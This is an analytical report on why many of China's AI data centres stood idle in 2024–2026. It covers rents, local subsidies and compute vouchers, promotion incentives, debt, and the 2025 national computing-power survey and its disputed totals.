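Better engineers could sometimes raise utilisation without new customers or new chips. Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) describes centres whose staff did not understand the software libraries that control the chips. Utilisation stayed low until the manufacturer's engineers tuned the system, and then rose above 80%. The newspaper doesn't name the centres, and manufacturers have an interest in such stories. Still, a rise that large suggests some idleness came from poor operation.

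Many centres were also too small for the large-scale training their owners had planned. According to CAICT's November 2025 report, training a large general-purpose model requires a single cluster of about 10,000 high-end cards, with a capacity measured in exaflops. Hong Rui told Wallstreetcn that some early centres had only a few dozen to a couple of hundred machines. At eight cards per machine, 200 machines hold 1,600 cards. The owners had paid for equipment designed for large-scale training but could not sell that capability.

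Owners could not easily solve this by pooling their centres, because long-distance cables are much slower than the links inside one building. Many centres also mixed Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend chips, which run different software. A company could therefore lack training capacity even while thousands of chips in the country sat idle.

Smaller centres can still train small models, adapt existing ones and run inference. CAICT considers a few hundred petaflops enough for models with up to tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Only about 320 A100 cards provide 100 petaflops at their FP16 rating. Many of the new centres were large enough for this work, so size alone does not explain why they stood idle.

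The market for training shrank before many centres opened. By about June 2024, Hong said, companies could see that spending more on training no longer brought a matching improvement. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI, said his company would stop pursuing the largest models. According to Wallstreetcn, nearly half of the large models registered with the authorities had moved towards applications by the second half of 2024. A centre takes 12 to 24 months to build, so one planned during the training rush of 2023 could easily open after demand had fallen.

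Inference did not replace the lost work straight away. Businesses had few AI applications they could use widely, partly because models still made too many mistakes. Liu Jingqian, a China Telecom expert, told Wallstreetcn that the existing demand came in short bursts. A training customer might rent a whole cluster for months, while an application might need a few servers during the day and almost none at night.

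TechSpot and others add that inference needs computers near users, which put inland sites at a disadvantage. That is true of self-driving vehicles and some factory controls, but less so of the reasoning models that became popular in 2025. Such a model can take dozens of seconds to answer, so a user would hardly notice another 20 or even 100 milliseconds of delay. Remote centres had more serious disadvantages. The Strategist points to a shortage of fibre-optic cable, which raised operators' transmission costs, and difficulty finding skilled workers and local customers.

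### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, cost much less to train and was free to download. Sixth Tone presents R1's release as the event that ended the boom.

The glut began before R1 came out. Light Reading's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) reported in September 2024 that companies had built too much, lacked the skills for complex AI work and had overestimated demand. Wang Wei, chief technology officer of the cloud software company ZStack, told Wallstreetcn that the market had been much cooler in 2024 than in 2023 and that many cards were still in their packaging. Wallstreetcn published his comments three days after R1 came out, too soon for the model to have caused a year of weak demand.

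R1 made things worse for training centres, because a company that could download a strong model had less reason to make its own. Sixth Tone, citing the *Economic Observer*, writes that 144 companies registered large language models in 2024 but only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training in 2025.

But companies also wanted to run their own copies of R1, and AIwire reports strong demand for the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. The H20 is much slower than the H100 at training but has plenty of fast memory, which helps it answer requests. DeepSeek therefore reduced demand for training and increased demand for inference, while owners of small training clusters had mostly bought chips for training.

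### The collapse in rents

At the peak, a server with eight H100s rented for about 180,000 yuan a month (about $25,000). By early 2025 the rent had fallen to 75,000 yuan, according to TechSpot's account of the MIT Technology Review investigation. That is a drop of 58%, from about 31 yuan to 13 yuan per chip per hour.

A hypothetical centre of 1,000 H100s, or 125 servers, illustrates the effect on an owner. Its annual rental income would be as follows.

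| Monthly rent per server | All servers rented | 30% rented |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 yuan | 270 million yuan | 81 million yuan |
| 75,000 yuan | 113 million yuan | 34 million yuan |

At the black-market price of 200,000 yuan each, the chips would cost 200 million yuan. An owner who rented out every server at the peak rate would collect that much in nine months, which explains why people with no experience of computing wanted to join in. At the lower rent, with 30% of servers rented, it would take almost six years, not counting running costs. The western centre described in *Science and Technology Daily* was about the same size and cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. Similar running costs would use up nearly all of the 34 million yuan collected each year at the lower rent. Some operators left their centres switched off rather than run them at a loss.

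The H100 was among the best chips in China, so the fall in its rent suggests that the glut was not limited to inferior chips, as a popular explanation holds. Some fall was inevitable because hoarding had inflated the peak rent. Even so, owners selling surplus chips found few buyers, and good chips also seem to have been hard to rent out when they were in clusters too small for training.

### Owners who did not need computing customers

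Some of the people who built these centres could benefit from them even without customers. According to AIwire, many of the firms and investors were pursuing subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans. A developer can use a loan or hold cheap land from the day the government grants it. Fang Cunbao, a data-centre project manager who left the industry at the beginning of 2025, said that early entrants had made money but that newer ones were "just people chasing policy loopholes".

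Local officials also had reasons to approve a centre without asking who would use it. The economy was weak after the pandemic, and officials needed new projects to support growth, on which their promotion partly depended. Huxiu points out that local governments judge a computing centre by its investment, number of racks and petaflops, all of which they can report when construction finishes. An empty centre could therefore be a success by these measures, whereas a company that runs a centre cares about the hours it sells and the cost of each answer.

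A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments built without considering the market because they thought government bodies and state firms would buy the computing power. This was plausible because the Chinese state owns the main telecom carriers and many large industrial companies, but every locality could make the same assumption and build for the same buyers.

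It is unclear how much of the building was done for these reasons. Fang and the other insiders speak from experience of particular projects, and nobody has published a count of owners who never intended to sell computing power. An owner who wanted a cheap loan and one who misjudged demand both end up with empty racks. Their motives still affect the remedy, because falling rents should discourage a builder who wants customers but have much less effect on one who wants land.

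### Did Beijing accept the waste?

Jimmy Goodrich, a technology adviser to the American research organisation RAND, blamed the glut on inexperienced companies and local governments. He suggested that the central government would probably see the underused centres as "a necessary evil to develop an important capability".

Some of Beijing's later conduct suggests that it did not regard the whole boom as a mistake. It held a high-level symposium on AI in early 2025 that stressed self-reliance, and it welcomed the continued growth of the national stock of computing power. The year-end total in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) is about twice CAICT's figure for March 2025, though the two may differ in precision.

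But Beijing did act on the idle centres. In 2025 the NDRC began a national assessment, tightened its scrutiny of new projects and barred local governments from small ones, while MIIT worked with the carriers on a network to sell spare capacity. In November 2026 *Economic Daily*, a central state newspaper, was still criticising local state-owned centres. It argued that developers should have specific uses and purchase agreements in place before a new project is approved. Beijing seems to have wanted more computing power and fewer badly planned centres, and Goodrich's phrase describes only the first of these aims.

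Goodrich also expected the government to take over struggling centres and hand them to more capable operators. *Economic Daily* was still recommending professional operators for local state-owned centres twenty months later, so any such transfers had evidently been limited.

It is more plausible that Beijing encouraged construction in 2023 and 2024 without knowing its full extent than that it knowingly accepted the waste. Central planners understood the risk, since they knew by 2022 that inland data centres had empty racks, and MIIT called for closer monitoring in its 2023 plan. But if they had known how many AI chips stood idle and where, the NDRC would have had less need for a national assessment in 2025.

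Whether the wasteful building added any lasting capability depends on how long the equipment stays useful. Sixth Tone compares the empty centres with the fibre-optic cables that American companies laid in the 1990s. As much as 85 to 95% of that fibre was unused after the dot-com crash, but it later carried traffic for Google and Netflix. Buildings and power connections can also sit unused for years and be put to use later. AI chips become outdated much faster. Huxiu warns that new generations now arrive every 12 months and that owners may have to write off their equipment within two years.

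Scarcity has slowed that decline for the best chips in China. Guo reports that some high-end cards can still fetch 70% of their original price after five years, and that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips were running at almost full capacity in 2026. Most centres with chips from smaller brands stood idle. Those chips have little supporting software, and companies were reluctant to rewrite their models to run on them.

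## Guizhou, Hohhot and Chongqing: subsidies, debt and local targets

A local official in China can gain from a new computing centre even if it stands empty, and someone else may cover the loss. Scholars explain this with one theory about how officials win promotion and another about who pays when a project fails. Guizhou, Hohhot and Chongqing have all made computing a priority, but the theories explain what happened in some of these places better than in others.

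### Promotion and rescue

Higher officials in the Communist Party appoint and promote lower ones. They can't observe everything a mayor does, so they compare mayors on results they can measure, especially economic growth. Economists call this a promotion tournament. In *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) studied provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

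Competition for promotion rewards local officials for building early. Construction adds to GDP in the year when builders spend the money, but a lack of customers becomes obvious only after the data centre opens, one or two years later. By then the officials may have moved to other jobs.

*Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu, 2012), however, found no evidence that the party gave officials higher rank for economic growth. Ties to top leaders, education and tax collection mattered more. *Does Performance Matter?* (Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan, 2018) partly reconciles these results, finding that growth improves the promotion chances of county leaders more than those of provincial leaders. If so, the promotion tournament should better explain a county's small computing centre than a province's whole strategy.

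The second theory is the soft budget constraint. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term for socialist state firms, which overspent because they expected the state to cover their losses. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin, 1995) showed why even a sensible lender may keep rescuing a bad borrower.

Suppose a city-owned company borrows 500 million yuan for a computing centre and then needs another 100 million to open it. The centre will earn only 200 million over its life, so the project loses 400 million. But the bank can't recover the first 500 million once the company has spent it, so its best choice is to lend another 100 million and get 200 million back. The company can foresee this, so the prospect of failure does little to deter it from taking the first loan.

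Officials may also have been wrong about demand, since the NDRC had encouraged poorer provinces to expect industry to follow the data. Irene and Nick cite *China Economic Weekly*, which found in February 2025 that several western regions had built AI computing parks expecting customers to come. Empty racks therefore can't prove either the tournament theory or the soft budget constraint. Better evidence for the tournament would be that officials were rewarded for the size of projects regardless of use, and better evidence for the soft budget constraint would be actual rescues.

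### Guizhou's early bet

Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province in the south-west, began developing data centres in 2013, according to Sinocities. W.Media's *More than a Dozen Large Data Centres to come up* reports that the province won approval for China's first big-data pilot zone in February 2016. Sinocities attributes part of this success to two close associates of Xi Jinping who helped win Beijing's support: Chen Min'er, then Guizhou's party secretary, and Chen Gang. Chen Min'er later joined the Politburo. His rise fits the tournament theory and the rival theory of personal ties equally well.

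Career advancement was probably not the only motive. *Storing data on the margins* (2022) describes Guizhou's data centres as part of a longer process of state-building in the region. *Post-socialist imaginaries of the Digital Third Front* examines how the economically lagging province presented itself as a strategic hub, and gives weight to the appeal of a digital future.

Gui'an, the new district that contains most of the centres, now has 27 major ones, including sites run by Huawei, Tencent and Apple. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Data centers anchor Gui'an's growth surge*, report a total of 160 EFLOPS, more than 98% of it from AI chips. The district also offers 2,364 flats to recent graduates, free for a year. The province's vouchers for computing cover up to 30% of eligible costs, with a limit of 5 million yuan for training, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Will Guizhou Emerge as China’s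 AI Data Centre Powerhouse?*

The magazine credits 177 vouchers with supporting transactions worth more than 10.5 billion yuan by January 2025. Even if every voucher had paid the full 5 million yuan, the total would be 885 million yuan, or about 8% of the value of those transactions. So customers must have paid for most of the computing themselves, and some would have bought it without a voucher.

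Construction continued despite low use. Roachell (2021), in *Conflicts of China's Data Center Industry*, had already described Guizhou's centres as underused because the province had no major economic zone nearby.

### What Guizhou gained and owed

Guizhou's economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, enough to double its size, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) attributes these figures to DSET, a research institute in Taiwan. Data centres help explain the gap because they need a lot of equipment but few workers, although they are only part of the provincial economy.

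People who live near the centres were more positive. One resident of Gui'an told the news agency AFP that villagers could now find work nearby instead of leaving, and others mentioned better roads and two new universities. China restricts criticism of central policy, so reporters might not have heard from people who had lost out. But Yang and Liu report 22,300 new permanent residents in the district in 2025, which also suggests that it is attracting people.

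The government's finances are much weaker. In 2024 Guizhou ranked 30th among China's provinces for debt relative to revenue and 27th for debt relative to GDP, with 1st being the lightest burden. The Straits Times attributes the debt to infrastructure spending and incentives for data-centre builders, but does not give the share from each. Guizhou also borrowed heavily for roads and bridges, so most of the debt may have little to do with computing.

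The Strategist writes that Guizhou has not made a profit on its data centres, but gives no accounts to support this. A proper calculation would compare income from taxes, land payments and electricity sales with the subsidies. The subsidies are hard to total because they include tax breaks and discounted land as well as cash.

The best evidence of a soft budget in Guizhou is a road builder's debt restructuring. In December 2022 Zunyi Road and Bridge Construction, a state company in the province's second city, announced that banks had extended 15.6 billion yuan of its loans by 20 years, with no principal due for the first ten. Managers of other state companies in Guizhou could reasonably expect similar treatment, although the restructuring doesn't prove that any of them built a data centre because of that expectation.

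Corruption is another possible reason to overspend, because an official who takes a share of a contract gains whether or not anyone uses the building. Caixin's *Another Mayor of Provincial Capital Falls to Graft Probe* (2024) reports that investigators opened a case against the mayor of Guiyang, the provincial capital, in August 2024. The mayor had been the first director of Guizhou's big-data agency. Six months later investigators opened a case against another former director of the agency, according to Caixin's *Former Provincial Big Data Official Investigated for Corruption* (2025).

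Caixin's *Former Chairman of Guizhou Big Data Giant Probed in Corruption Sweep* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the campaign had reached at least six senior officials, including two former chairmen of the state-owned Guizhou Big Data Industry Group. The announcements use the standard phrase "serious violations of discipline and law" and don't specify whether the suspected offences involved data-centre contracts.

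### Hohhot's targets and funds

Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, had more than 100,000 P of computing power in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China advances green computing at AI power conference in Hohhot* (2025). Lian (2026), in *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”*, reports 125,000 P in June 2026, 96% of it from AI chips. By August it had reached 150,000 P, according to Yang, Jia and Xiong (2026), in *呼和浩特：绿电筑云 算力向新*. All three figures come from promotional accounts that do not state the numerical precision at which computing power was measured.

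The city's target for the end of 2026 is at least 400,000 P, more than the whole of Inner Mongolia had in August. To reach it, builders would have to add 250,000 P in a little over four months, after adding about 50,000 P in the previous thirteen months.

Regional policy also rewards size. In 2024 Inner Mongolia's government promised wind and solar development rights to owners of AI centres that cost at least 10 billion yuan and exceed 10,000 P. A centre must be operating before its owner receives the rights, but the rule sets no minimum level of use. The rule is good evidence for the tournament theory, or at least for its premise that officials reward what they can easily measure.

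Hohhot's own support is fairly small compared with the investment planned there. The city sets aside 128 million yuan a year, including 50 million for compute vouchers, 25 million for projects that use data and 20 million for AI model vouchers. It has also set up a 3 billion yuan fund to invest in computing, AI and data companies. Lian reports that the city planned 90 major technology projects for 2026, with a total investment of 200 billion yuan. The annual support is less than 0.1% of that sum, and the whole fund is 1.5%.

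Cheap power is worth far more to a builder than vouchers. Yang, Jia and Xiong estimate that a training cluster of 10,000 cards in Hohhot saves about 50 million yuan a year on electricity, as much as the city's entire voucher budget. The estimate is probably too high, but a large centre would still save much more on power than it could gain from its share of the vouchers.

The soft budget constraint explains less in Hohhot than in Guizhou, because much of Hohhot's capacity belongs to companies such as Huawei and ByteDance, which bear their own losses. The state carriers, which also have large centres there, have more reason to expect help from the state.

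Hohhot's vouchers are for computing that customers buy through a city trading platform, according to China Daily's *Financial support to boost Hohhot's computing and AI industries* (2025). By August 2026 the platform had arranged only 98 deals, worth 127 million yuan in total. China Mobile's AI centre in the city spent more than twice as much on electricity in 2025 alone, so most of the work must bypass the platform, probably because large customers sign contracts directly with operators. The platform's sales are therefore a poor measure of demand. Lian lists utilisation among the things the city still has to improve, but doesn't give a rate.

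### Chongqing and its district

Chongqing, a south-western municipality directly under the central government, sets targets for the AI computing that its hub can dispatch to users, wherever the machines are. The municipal government's draft plan set targets of 30,000 P for 2025, 50,000 P for 2026 and 110,000 P for 2027. The plan also required every district to set its own targets and made the results part of officials' assessments.

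Yuzhong, Chongqing's crowded old centre, already had such targets. The district government's *渝中区算力经济发展三年行动计划（2025—2027年）*, dated 27 August 2025, lists them alongside the city's goals for 2026.

| | Yuzhong 2025 | Yuzhong 2026 | Yuzhong 2027 | Whole city 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute under management (P) | 6,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 | 35,000 |
| AI compute under management (P) | 1,200 | 3,600 | 7,000 | 17,500 |
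| New users of computing services | 50 | 80 | 120 | – |

Yuzhong's officials cite an earlier city plan for 2024 to 2026 and did not copy these numbers from the draft, which refers to later party meetings and was probably written afterwards. The city was evidently passing targets to districts before the draft required it.

Yuzhong, a small district of Chongqing, was to supply 29% of the city's total capacity for 2026. It could do so without much new building, because the plan counts capacity that Yuzhong manages elsewhere. District officials wanted to bring together idle machines from around Chongqing and encourage local companies to build in Hami, in Xinjiang. Yuzhong, Chongqing and Xinjiang could then all count the same servers.

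The AI compute planned for 2027 equals about 7,000 H100s at FP16, while the target for new users that year is 120. A few large customers could fill that capacity, but the plan does not show that they exist.

Not every incentive in Chongqing favours size. The draft also set targets for the number of companies using computing power and told officials to balance income and spending on computing projects, which would make it harder for projects to keep running at a loss if the rule were enforced. The Yuzhong District Government's June 2025 subsidy rules offer up to 2 million yuan for a supply project and consider its revenue and the number of companies it serves, as well as its size.

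In June 2026 the Chongqing Municipal Government issued the final plan, which lowers the 2027 capacity target to 100,000 P and halves the target for new uses of AI to 100. The city cut its target for applications much more than its target for supply, but it kept the goal of 10,000 companies using computing power.

### How a compute voucher works

A compute voucher (算力券) usually lets a company that rents AI chips claim back part of the bill from the local government. Yizhuang, a high-tech district of Beijing, refunds up to 30% of the rent for AI chips but nothing for storage, networking or security, according to the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南*.

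A company in Yizhuang that rented 20 eight-chip servers for six months at 75,000 yuan each a month, the price of H100 servers in early 2025, would pay 9 million yuan in rent. If it spent another 1 million on storage and networking, its total cost would be 10 million. After receiving the company's contract, invoices and bank records, the district would pay it 30% of the rent, or 2.7 million yuan, reducing the total cost to 7.3 million.

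The company and its supplier must be unrelated. Without this rule, two firms with the same owner could rent chips to each other and collect 30% of an invented bill.

Yizhuang pays each company at most 20 million yuan a year from a budget of 100 million, so five large customers could use it all. At the same rent, the budget would support about 3,000 chips for a year. If Hohhot also refunded 30%, its 50 million yuan would support about 1,500 H100s, roughly 1% of the capacity it claims at FP16. Vouchers on this scale can help individual companies but are too small to fill a city's empty centres.

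### Rich cities and western centres

Cities compete on how generous these schemes are. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization announced 600 million yuan in vouchers in July 2025. *关于加快推进智能算力发展和应用的通知* (Xiamen Municipal Government, 2024) offers a higher rate but has a much smaller budget. *筑牢算力底座 赋能千行百业* (Wang, 2026) describes a more modest scheme in Qingdao.

| Place | Share of cost refunded | Limit per company | Budget |
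|---|---|---|---|
| Yizhuang, Beijing | 30% | 20 million yuan a year | 100 million a year |
| Shanghai | 30%; up to 100% for a year with district money | – | 600 million in total |
| Xiamen | 50% | – | 50 million a year |
| Qingdao | 20% | 1 million; 5 million for developers of large models | – |
| Guizhou | 30% | 5 million for training | – |
| Hohhot | – | – | 50 million a year |

Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reports that places with healthy finances issue most of the vouchers. One southern city pays each company up to 10 million yuan a year, ten times the limit in a north-eastern provincial capital. Some schemes also favour large customers. For example, the 2026 rules of the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology include a category that requires a computing contract of at least 20 million yuan.

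A voucher in an eastern city can hurt a western centre even if it covers computing from anywhere. Suppose an eastern centre charges 100 yuan for a job and a western one charges 85, but using the western centre adds 12 yuan in network costs that the voucher doesn't cover.

| | Eastern centre | Western centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rent | 100 | 85 |
| Extra network cost | 0 | 12 |
| Total without a voucher | 100 | 97 |
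| Refund of 30% of rent | 30 | 25.5 |
| Total with a voucher | 70 | 71.5 |

The voucher makes the eastern centre cheaper because it reduces the difference in rent but not the network cost. If the western centre were much cheaper to begin with, the customer would still choose it.

Vouchers can also influence where companies settle. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) limits the subsidy to organisations operating in Shanghai. This gives start-ups a reason to move there, and western cities lose possible local customers. A western city could subsidise customers in the east, but it would be paying part of the computing bills of companies in a richer city.

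Some eastern cities are also adding their own computing centres, which compete directly with those inland. According to Huanqiu, the cities want to offer local companies low-latency computing as well as vouchers. Guangzhou, for example, has proposed in a policy text from its Industry and Information Technology Bureau to pay up to 30% of the investment in major new AI centres, with a maximum of 50 million yuan each.

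Officials in the Yangtze River Delta told Huanqiu they knew they should build according to local needs, but felt pressure when neighbouring cities raised subsidies and added capacity. The tournament theory predicts something close to this, since an official who holds back may fall behind rivals even when doing so is sensible. Xi Jinping has rebuked provinces for crowding into the same industries.

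### How financing vehicles entered

Local government financing vehicles used to earn much of their income from preparing land and building infrastructure. That business shrank when China's property market slumped, and computing offered a new use for their experience with land, construction and loans.

Wen and Wang describe how a vehicle owned by the government of Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, entered the business. It set up a computing subsidiary in August 2024 and switched on its first cluster in March 2025. The first phase cost about 488 million yuan and supplied 2,000 P. The full project was to cost 2.2 billion yuan and supply 10,000 P. The subsidiary planned to build to order for large customers, sell long contracts to smaller ones and charge others by use.

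The company entered after the market for training had begun to weaken, which looks like the result of a soft budget. But Shenzhen has many AI companies, and the project might have found enough customers among them.

Another vehicle, in Jinan, the capital of Shandong, invested in a 1,000 P centre in 2023 and later helped create a service for building AI models. Another, a road company owned by Yunnan province, worked with Huawei to set up a main data centre, a backup and 35 small sites, largely for its own transport business. This carries less risk of idle machines because the owner is also the main customer.

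Wen and Wang, who work for the credit-rating agency Dagong, argue that such companies avoid blind expansion by building for local needs. They report investment and capacity but not the computing businesses' revenue or utilisation, so their evidence doesn't show that the projects can repay their debts. Rating agencies also usually earn fees from the borrowers they rate.

Some local governments have since found ways around Beijing's restrictions on new centres. According to Huanqiu, they may ask a private company to lead a project, or have a state firm buy servers without building a centre. The head of a state firm in eastern China said this avoided "window guidance", put less strain on the firm's cash and let it own the chips. However, the chips may lose their value long before the firm finishes paying for them.

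### The case for local competition

Local competition produced computing capacity quickly. *打通普惠算力落地“最后一公里”* (Cao, 2026) reports that AI compute in Anhui, an eastern province, grew from about 800 P in 2023 to 48,000 P at the end of 2025. A single national builder would have had to choose sites and negotiate with every province, and might have taken much longer.

Demand also grew. Huanqiu reports that AI models in China processed more than 140 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day by March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024. Some centres that looked wasteful in 2024 may have become useful if they had suitable chips and competent operators.

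CAICT defends the expansion of computing more broadly, arguing that it and the policies supporting it raised GDP. This is almost certainly true in the short run, but spending on an empty data centre also raises GDP. The stronger argument is that companies could use the new capacity sooner than they would have under a centrally planned programme.

Defenders can also argue that competition spread the risk. When many cities try different sites, chips and business models, one failure does the country little harm and other cities can learn from it. This works only if the projects fail for different reasons. Suppose 100 centres each have a 30% chance of failing. About 30 will fail if the failures are independent, but if all the centres depend on the same customers, there may be a 30% chance that nearly all fail together.

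The centres of 2023 and 2024 were closer to the second case, because many builders had copied one another and were counting on the same demand for training. Local ownership spreads losses only if each locality covers its own. When state banks extend the repayment period on the loans, as they did in Zunyi, part of the loss moves from the city that built the project to the national banking system.

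## The 2025 national survey of computing power

In the spring of 2025, the NDRC, MIIT and the NDA ordered a joint national survey of computing power. They wanted to know what companies had built, were building and planned to build, including how many chips were in each place. MIIT had collected its own figures only three months earlier. Local governments passed both orders on to companies, and Shanghai's notices show how the two counts worked.

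### Two counts in four months

MIIT ran the count every year. In January 2024, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2024) asked companies for stamped forms on data centres that were in use, under construction or planned. A year later, it moved the count online. In a notice dated 6 January, the commission (2025) gave companies until 13 January to register each centre or update its entry on the China Computing Power Platform, a national website.

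In both years the count covered centres with more than 100 standard racks. A standard rack is a unit of 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold was 250 kilowatts. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a site could hold nearly 200 of these chips without being counted.

The joint survey recorded computing power as of midnight on 31 March 2025. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization sent its notice in mid-April to telecom carriers, cloud companies and firms that run computing infrastructure.

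| | MIIT's count | Joint survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by | MIIT | NDRC, MIIT and NDA |
| Coverage | Centres above 100 standard racks | General-purpose and AI computing: built, under construction or planned |
| Method | Online register | Stamped paper forms and a USB stick |
| Deadline in Shanghai | 13 January 2025 | 22 April 2025 |

For each project, companies had to report the investment, the state of construction and operation, computing capacity, the number of standard racks and the rack-up rate. They also had to report the number of chips, the share made in China, the designed energy efficiency and the share of green electricity.

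The chip questions were probably the most valuable to the central government. An official who knows the number of chips and their total capacity can often work out which model they are. For example, 1,000 chips with a total capacity of 312 P at FP16 are probably Nvidia A100s. This works less well for a centre with several kinds of chip, because a mix of a few hundred H100s and much weaker chips could have the same total.

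The notice's list of questions includes the rack-up rate but not the utilisation rate. The list ends with "and other content" (等内容), so the form may have asked about utilisation under the heading of operation. If it did not, the agencies learned how many chips companies had but not how many were in use.

### How the figures reached the central government

Companies filled in the form, stamped two paper copies and delivered them, along with an electronic version, to the city commission. In each province the planning, industry and data offices ran the survey for the three central agencies.

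Shanghai's notice is dated Thursday 17 April, and the forms were due the following Tuesday. A company that already had its January figures could copy much of the information, but one that rented space to others would have struggled to find out in three working days which chips its tenants had installed.

The commission made each company primarily responsible for the truth of its figures and said it would trace errors and hold people to account, but it did not name a penalty. Companies could not normally change their figures after submitting them. That rule would stop them from adjusting their answers once they saw how officials used them, but it would also discourage honest corrections to a form completed in a hurry.

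The commission also forbade companies to leak or sell survey data to any organisation or person. It didn't explain why, but the figures would have been commercially valuable. They would also have interested the US government, since the number of foreign chips in Chinese data centres would help it judge how well its export controls were working.

### What companies could get wrong or hide

The survey probably left out some machines. Shanghai's notice sets no minimum size, but it is addressed to companies that supply computing, so a bank or university with its own AI servers may never have received the form. The survey also covered only two types of computing, which did not include supercomputing.

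Smuggled chips are even harder to count. An owner who bought H100s on the black market might fear a customs investigation, or worry that a leak would expose the supplier. It would be safest to leave the chips out or report them as an older model. An official who saw only the form could not detect this. Electricity bills might reveal that servers were missing from the form, but not that the chips had been reported as the wrong model.

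Double counting can happen when one company owns the building and another owns the servers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's delivered data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of what it occupies. If ByteDance and its landlords both reported the same racks, officials would count them twice. If only the landlords replied, officials might learn about the racks but not the chips.

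For the survey, Shanghai asked about facilities built in the city, wherever their customers were. If every province did the same, the survey avoided one kind of double counting, because a server in Xinjiang that Chongqing also counts towards its own targets would appear only in Xinjiang's return.

Owners and officials also had reasons to exaggerate. A company that had won a subsidy by promising 1,000 P would not want to report 600 P to the government that paid it. In Shanghai, the commission that collected the survey forms also announced the city's compute vouchers.

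Local officials had a reason to want a high rack-up rate. The July 2024 action plan discourages large new projects in cities where servers fill less than 50% of the rack space in data centres open for at least a year. A city with servers in 4,700 of its 10,000 racks could reach 50% if companies reported another 300 racks as full.

A separate NDA survey in early 2025, on the data that organisations produce and store, gave respondents more protection. Its rules cite China's Statistics Law, which requires truthful answers and forbids officials from using information that identifies respondents for anything except statistics. Shanghai's notice on the computing power survey does not mention this law. The notice's stated aims include improving the layout of computing centres, so a company could reasonably expect its answers to affect decisions about its next project.

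### No published results and few inspections

The NDA's working group published the findings of the data survey, based on 14,400 valid responses, in *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*. The three agencies do not appear to have published any results from the survey of computing power, so outsiders can't see how many companies replied, how many chips they reported or how many forms officials rejected.

CAICT's total of 748 EFLOPS of AI compute is for the end of March 2025, the same date as the survey. The matching dates may be a coincidence. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) gives an MIIT total of 788 EFLOPS for the end of June, which suggests that the ministry was already updating its figures every few months.

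There is also no public evidence that officials visited data centres to check the survey answers. In 2025, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization did combine paper checks with site visits, but this was for its annual energy inspections of data centres with more than 800 standard racks, or 2 megawatts. The inspectors were checking energy use against legal limits, so they had no need to open a server and identify its chips.

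### Why the public totals disagree

Most published totals of China's computing power differ because they measure different things.

| Total | Source | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 EFLOPS | CAICT | 2023 | All compute in data centres |
| 435 EFLOPS | CAICT | 2023 | All servers shipped over six years |
| 280 EFLOPS (FP32) | NDA | End of 2024 | All compute, including 90 EFLOPS of AI compute |
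| 725.3 EFLOPS | IDC and Inspur | 2024 | AI compute |
| 748 EFLOPS (FP16) | CAICT | March 2025 | AI compute |
| 788 EFLOPS | MIIT | June 2025 | AI compute |
| At least 7,000 centres | CAICT engineer | June 2025 | Centres licensed by MIIT |
| Over 24 gigawatts | SemiAnalysis | September 2026 | More than 1,000 facilities |

The widest gap in the table is between two figures for AI compute in 2024. Huanqiu gives the AI share as 90 of the 280 EFLOPS reported in the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025). Gu (2025) cites a figure of 725.3 EFLOPS from the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, about eight times Huanqiu's.

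Numerical precision can explain the gap between the NDA's and IDC's figures. The NDA used FP32, and IDC almost certainly used FP16, because its figure is very close to CAICT's FP16 total for the following March. A mix of chips could plausibly average eight times as much computing power at FP16 as at FP32, so the NDA and IDC could be describing the same machines.

Judging by the NDA's figure, China very probably passed its 2025 target of 105 EFLOPS of AI compute, if the official totals are roughly right. The country had 90 EFLOPS at FP32 by the end of 2024. Between March and December 2025, the official total rose from 748 to more than 1,590 EFLOPS, apparently at FP16. Even if every added chip had the A100's 16-to-1 ratio of FP16 to FP32 performance, the increase would equal about 53 EFLOPS at FP32, bringing the total to more than 140.

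CAICT's two totals for 2023 are more troubling, because precision does not seem to explain the gap between them. *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025) reports 230 EFLOPS based on a count of data centres, but 435 EFLOPS based on the servers that manufacturers shipped over six years. AI servers account for two-thirds of the larger total.

Two-thirds of 435 EFLOPS is 290 EFLOPS, or about 254 trillion operations a second for each of the 1.14 million AI servers that CAICT counted. A server with eight A100s is rated at 156 trillion in FP32 and about 2,500 trillion in FP16, so CAICT was probably using FP32. On that basis, the shipped servers provided almost four times the 76 EFLOPS of AI compute that official statistics showed for June 2024.

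The two methods give similar results for non-AI compute. Shipments imply 145 EFLOPS of general-purpose compute. Subtracting AI compute from the data-centre total leaves at least 154 EFLOPS, since AI compute can hardly have been higher in 2023 than the 76 EFLOPS of mid-2024. Nearly all of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from AI servers.

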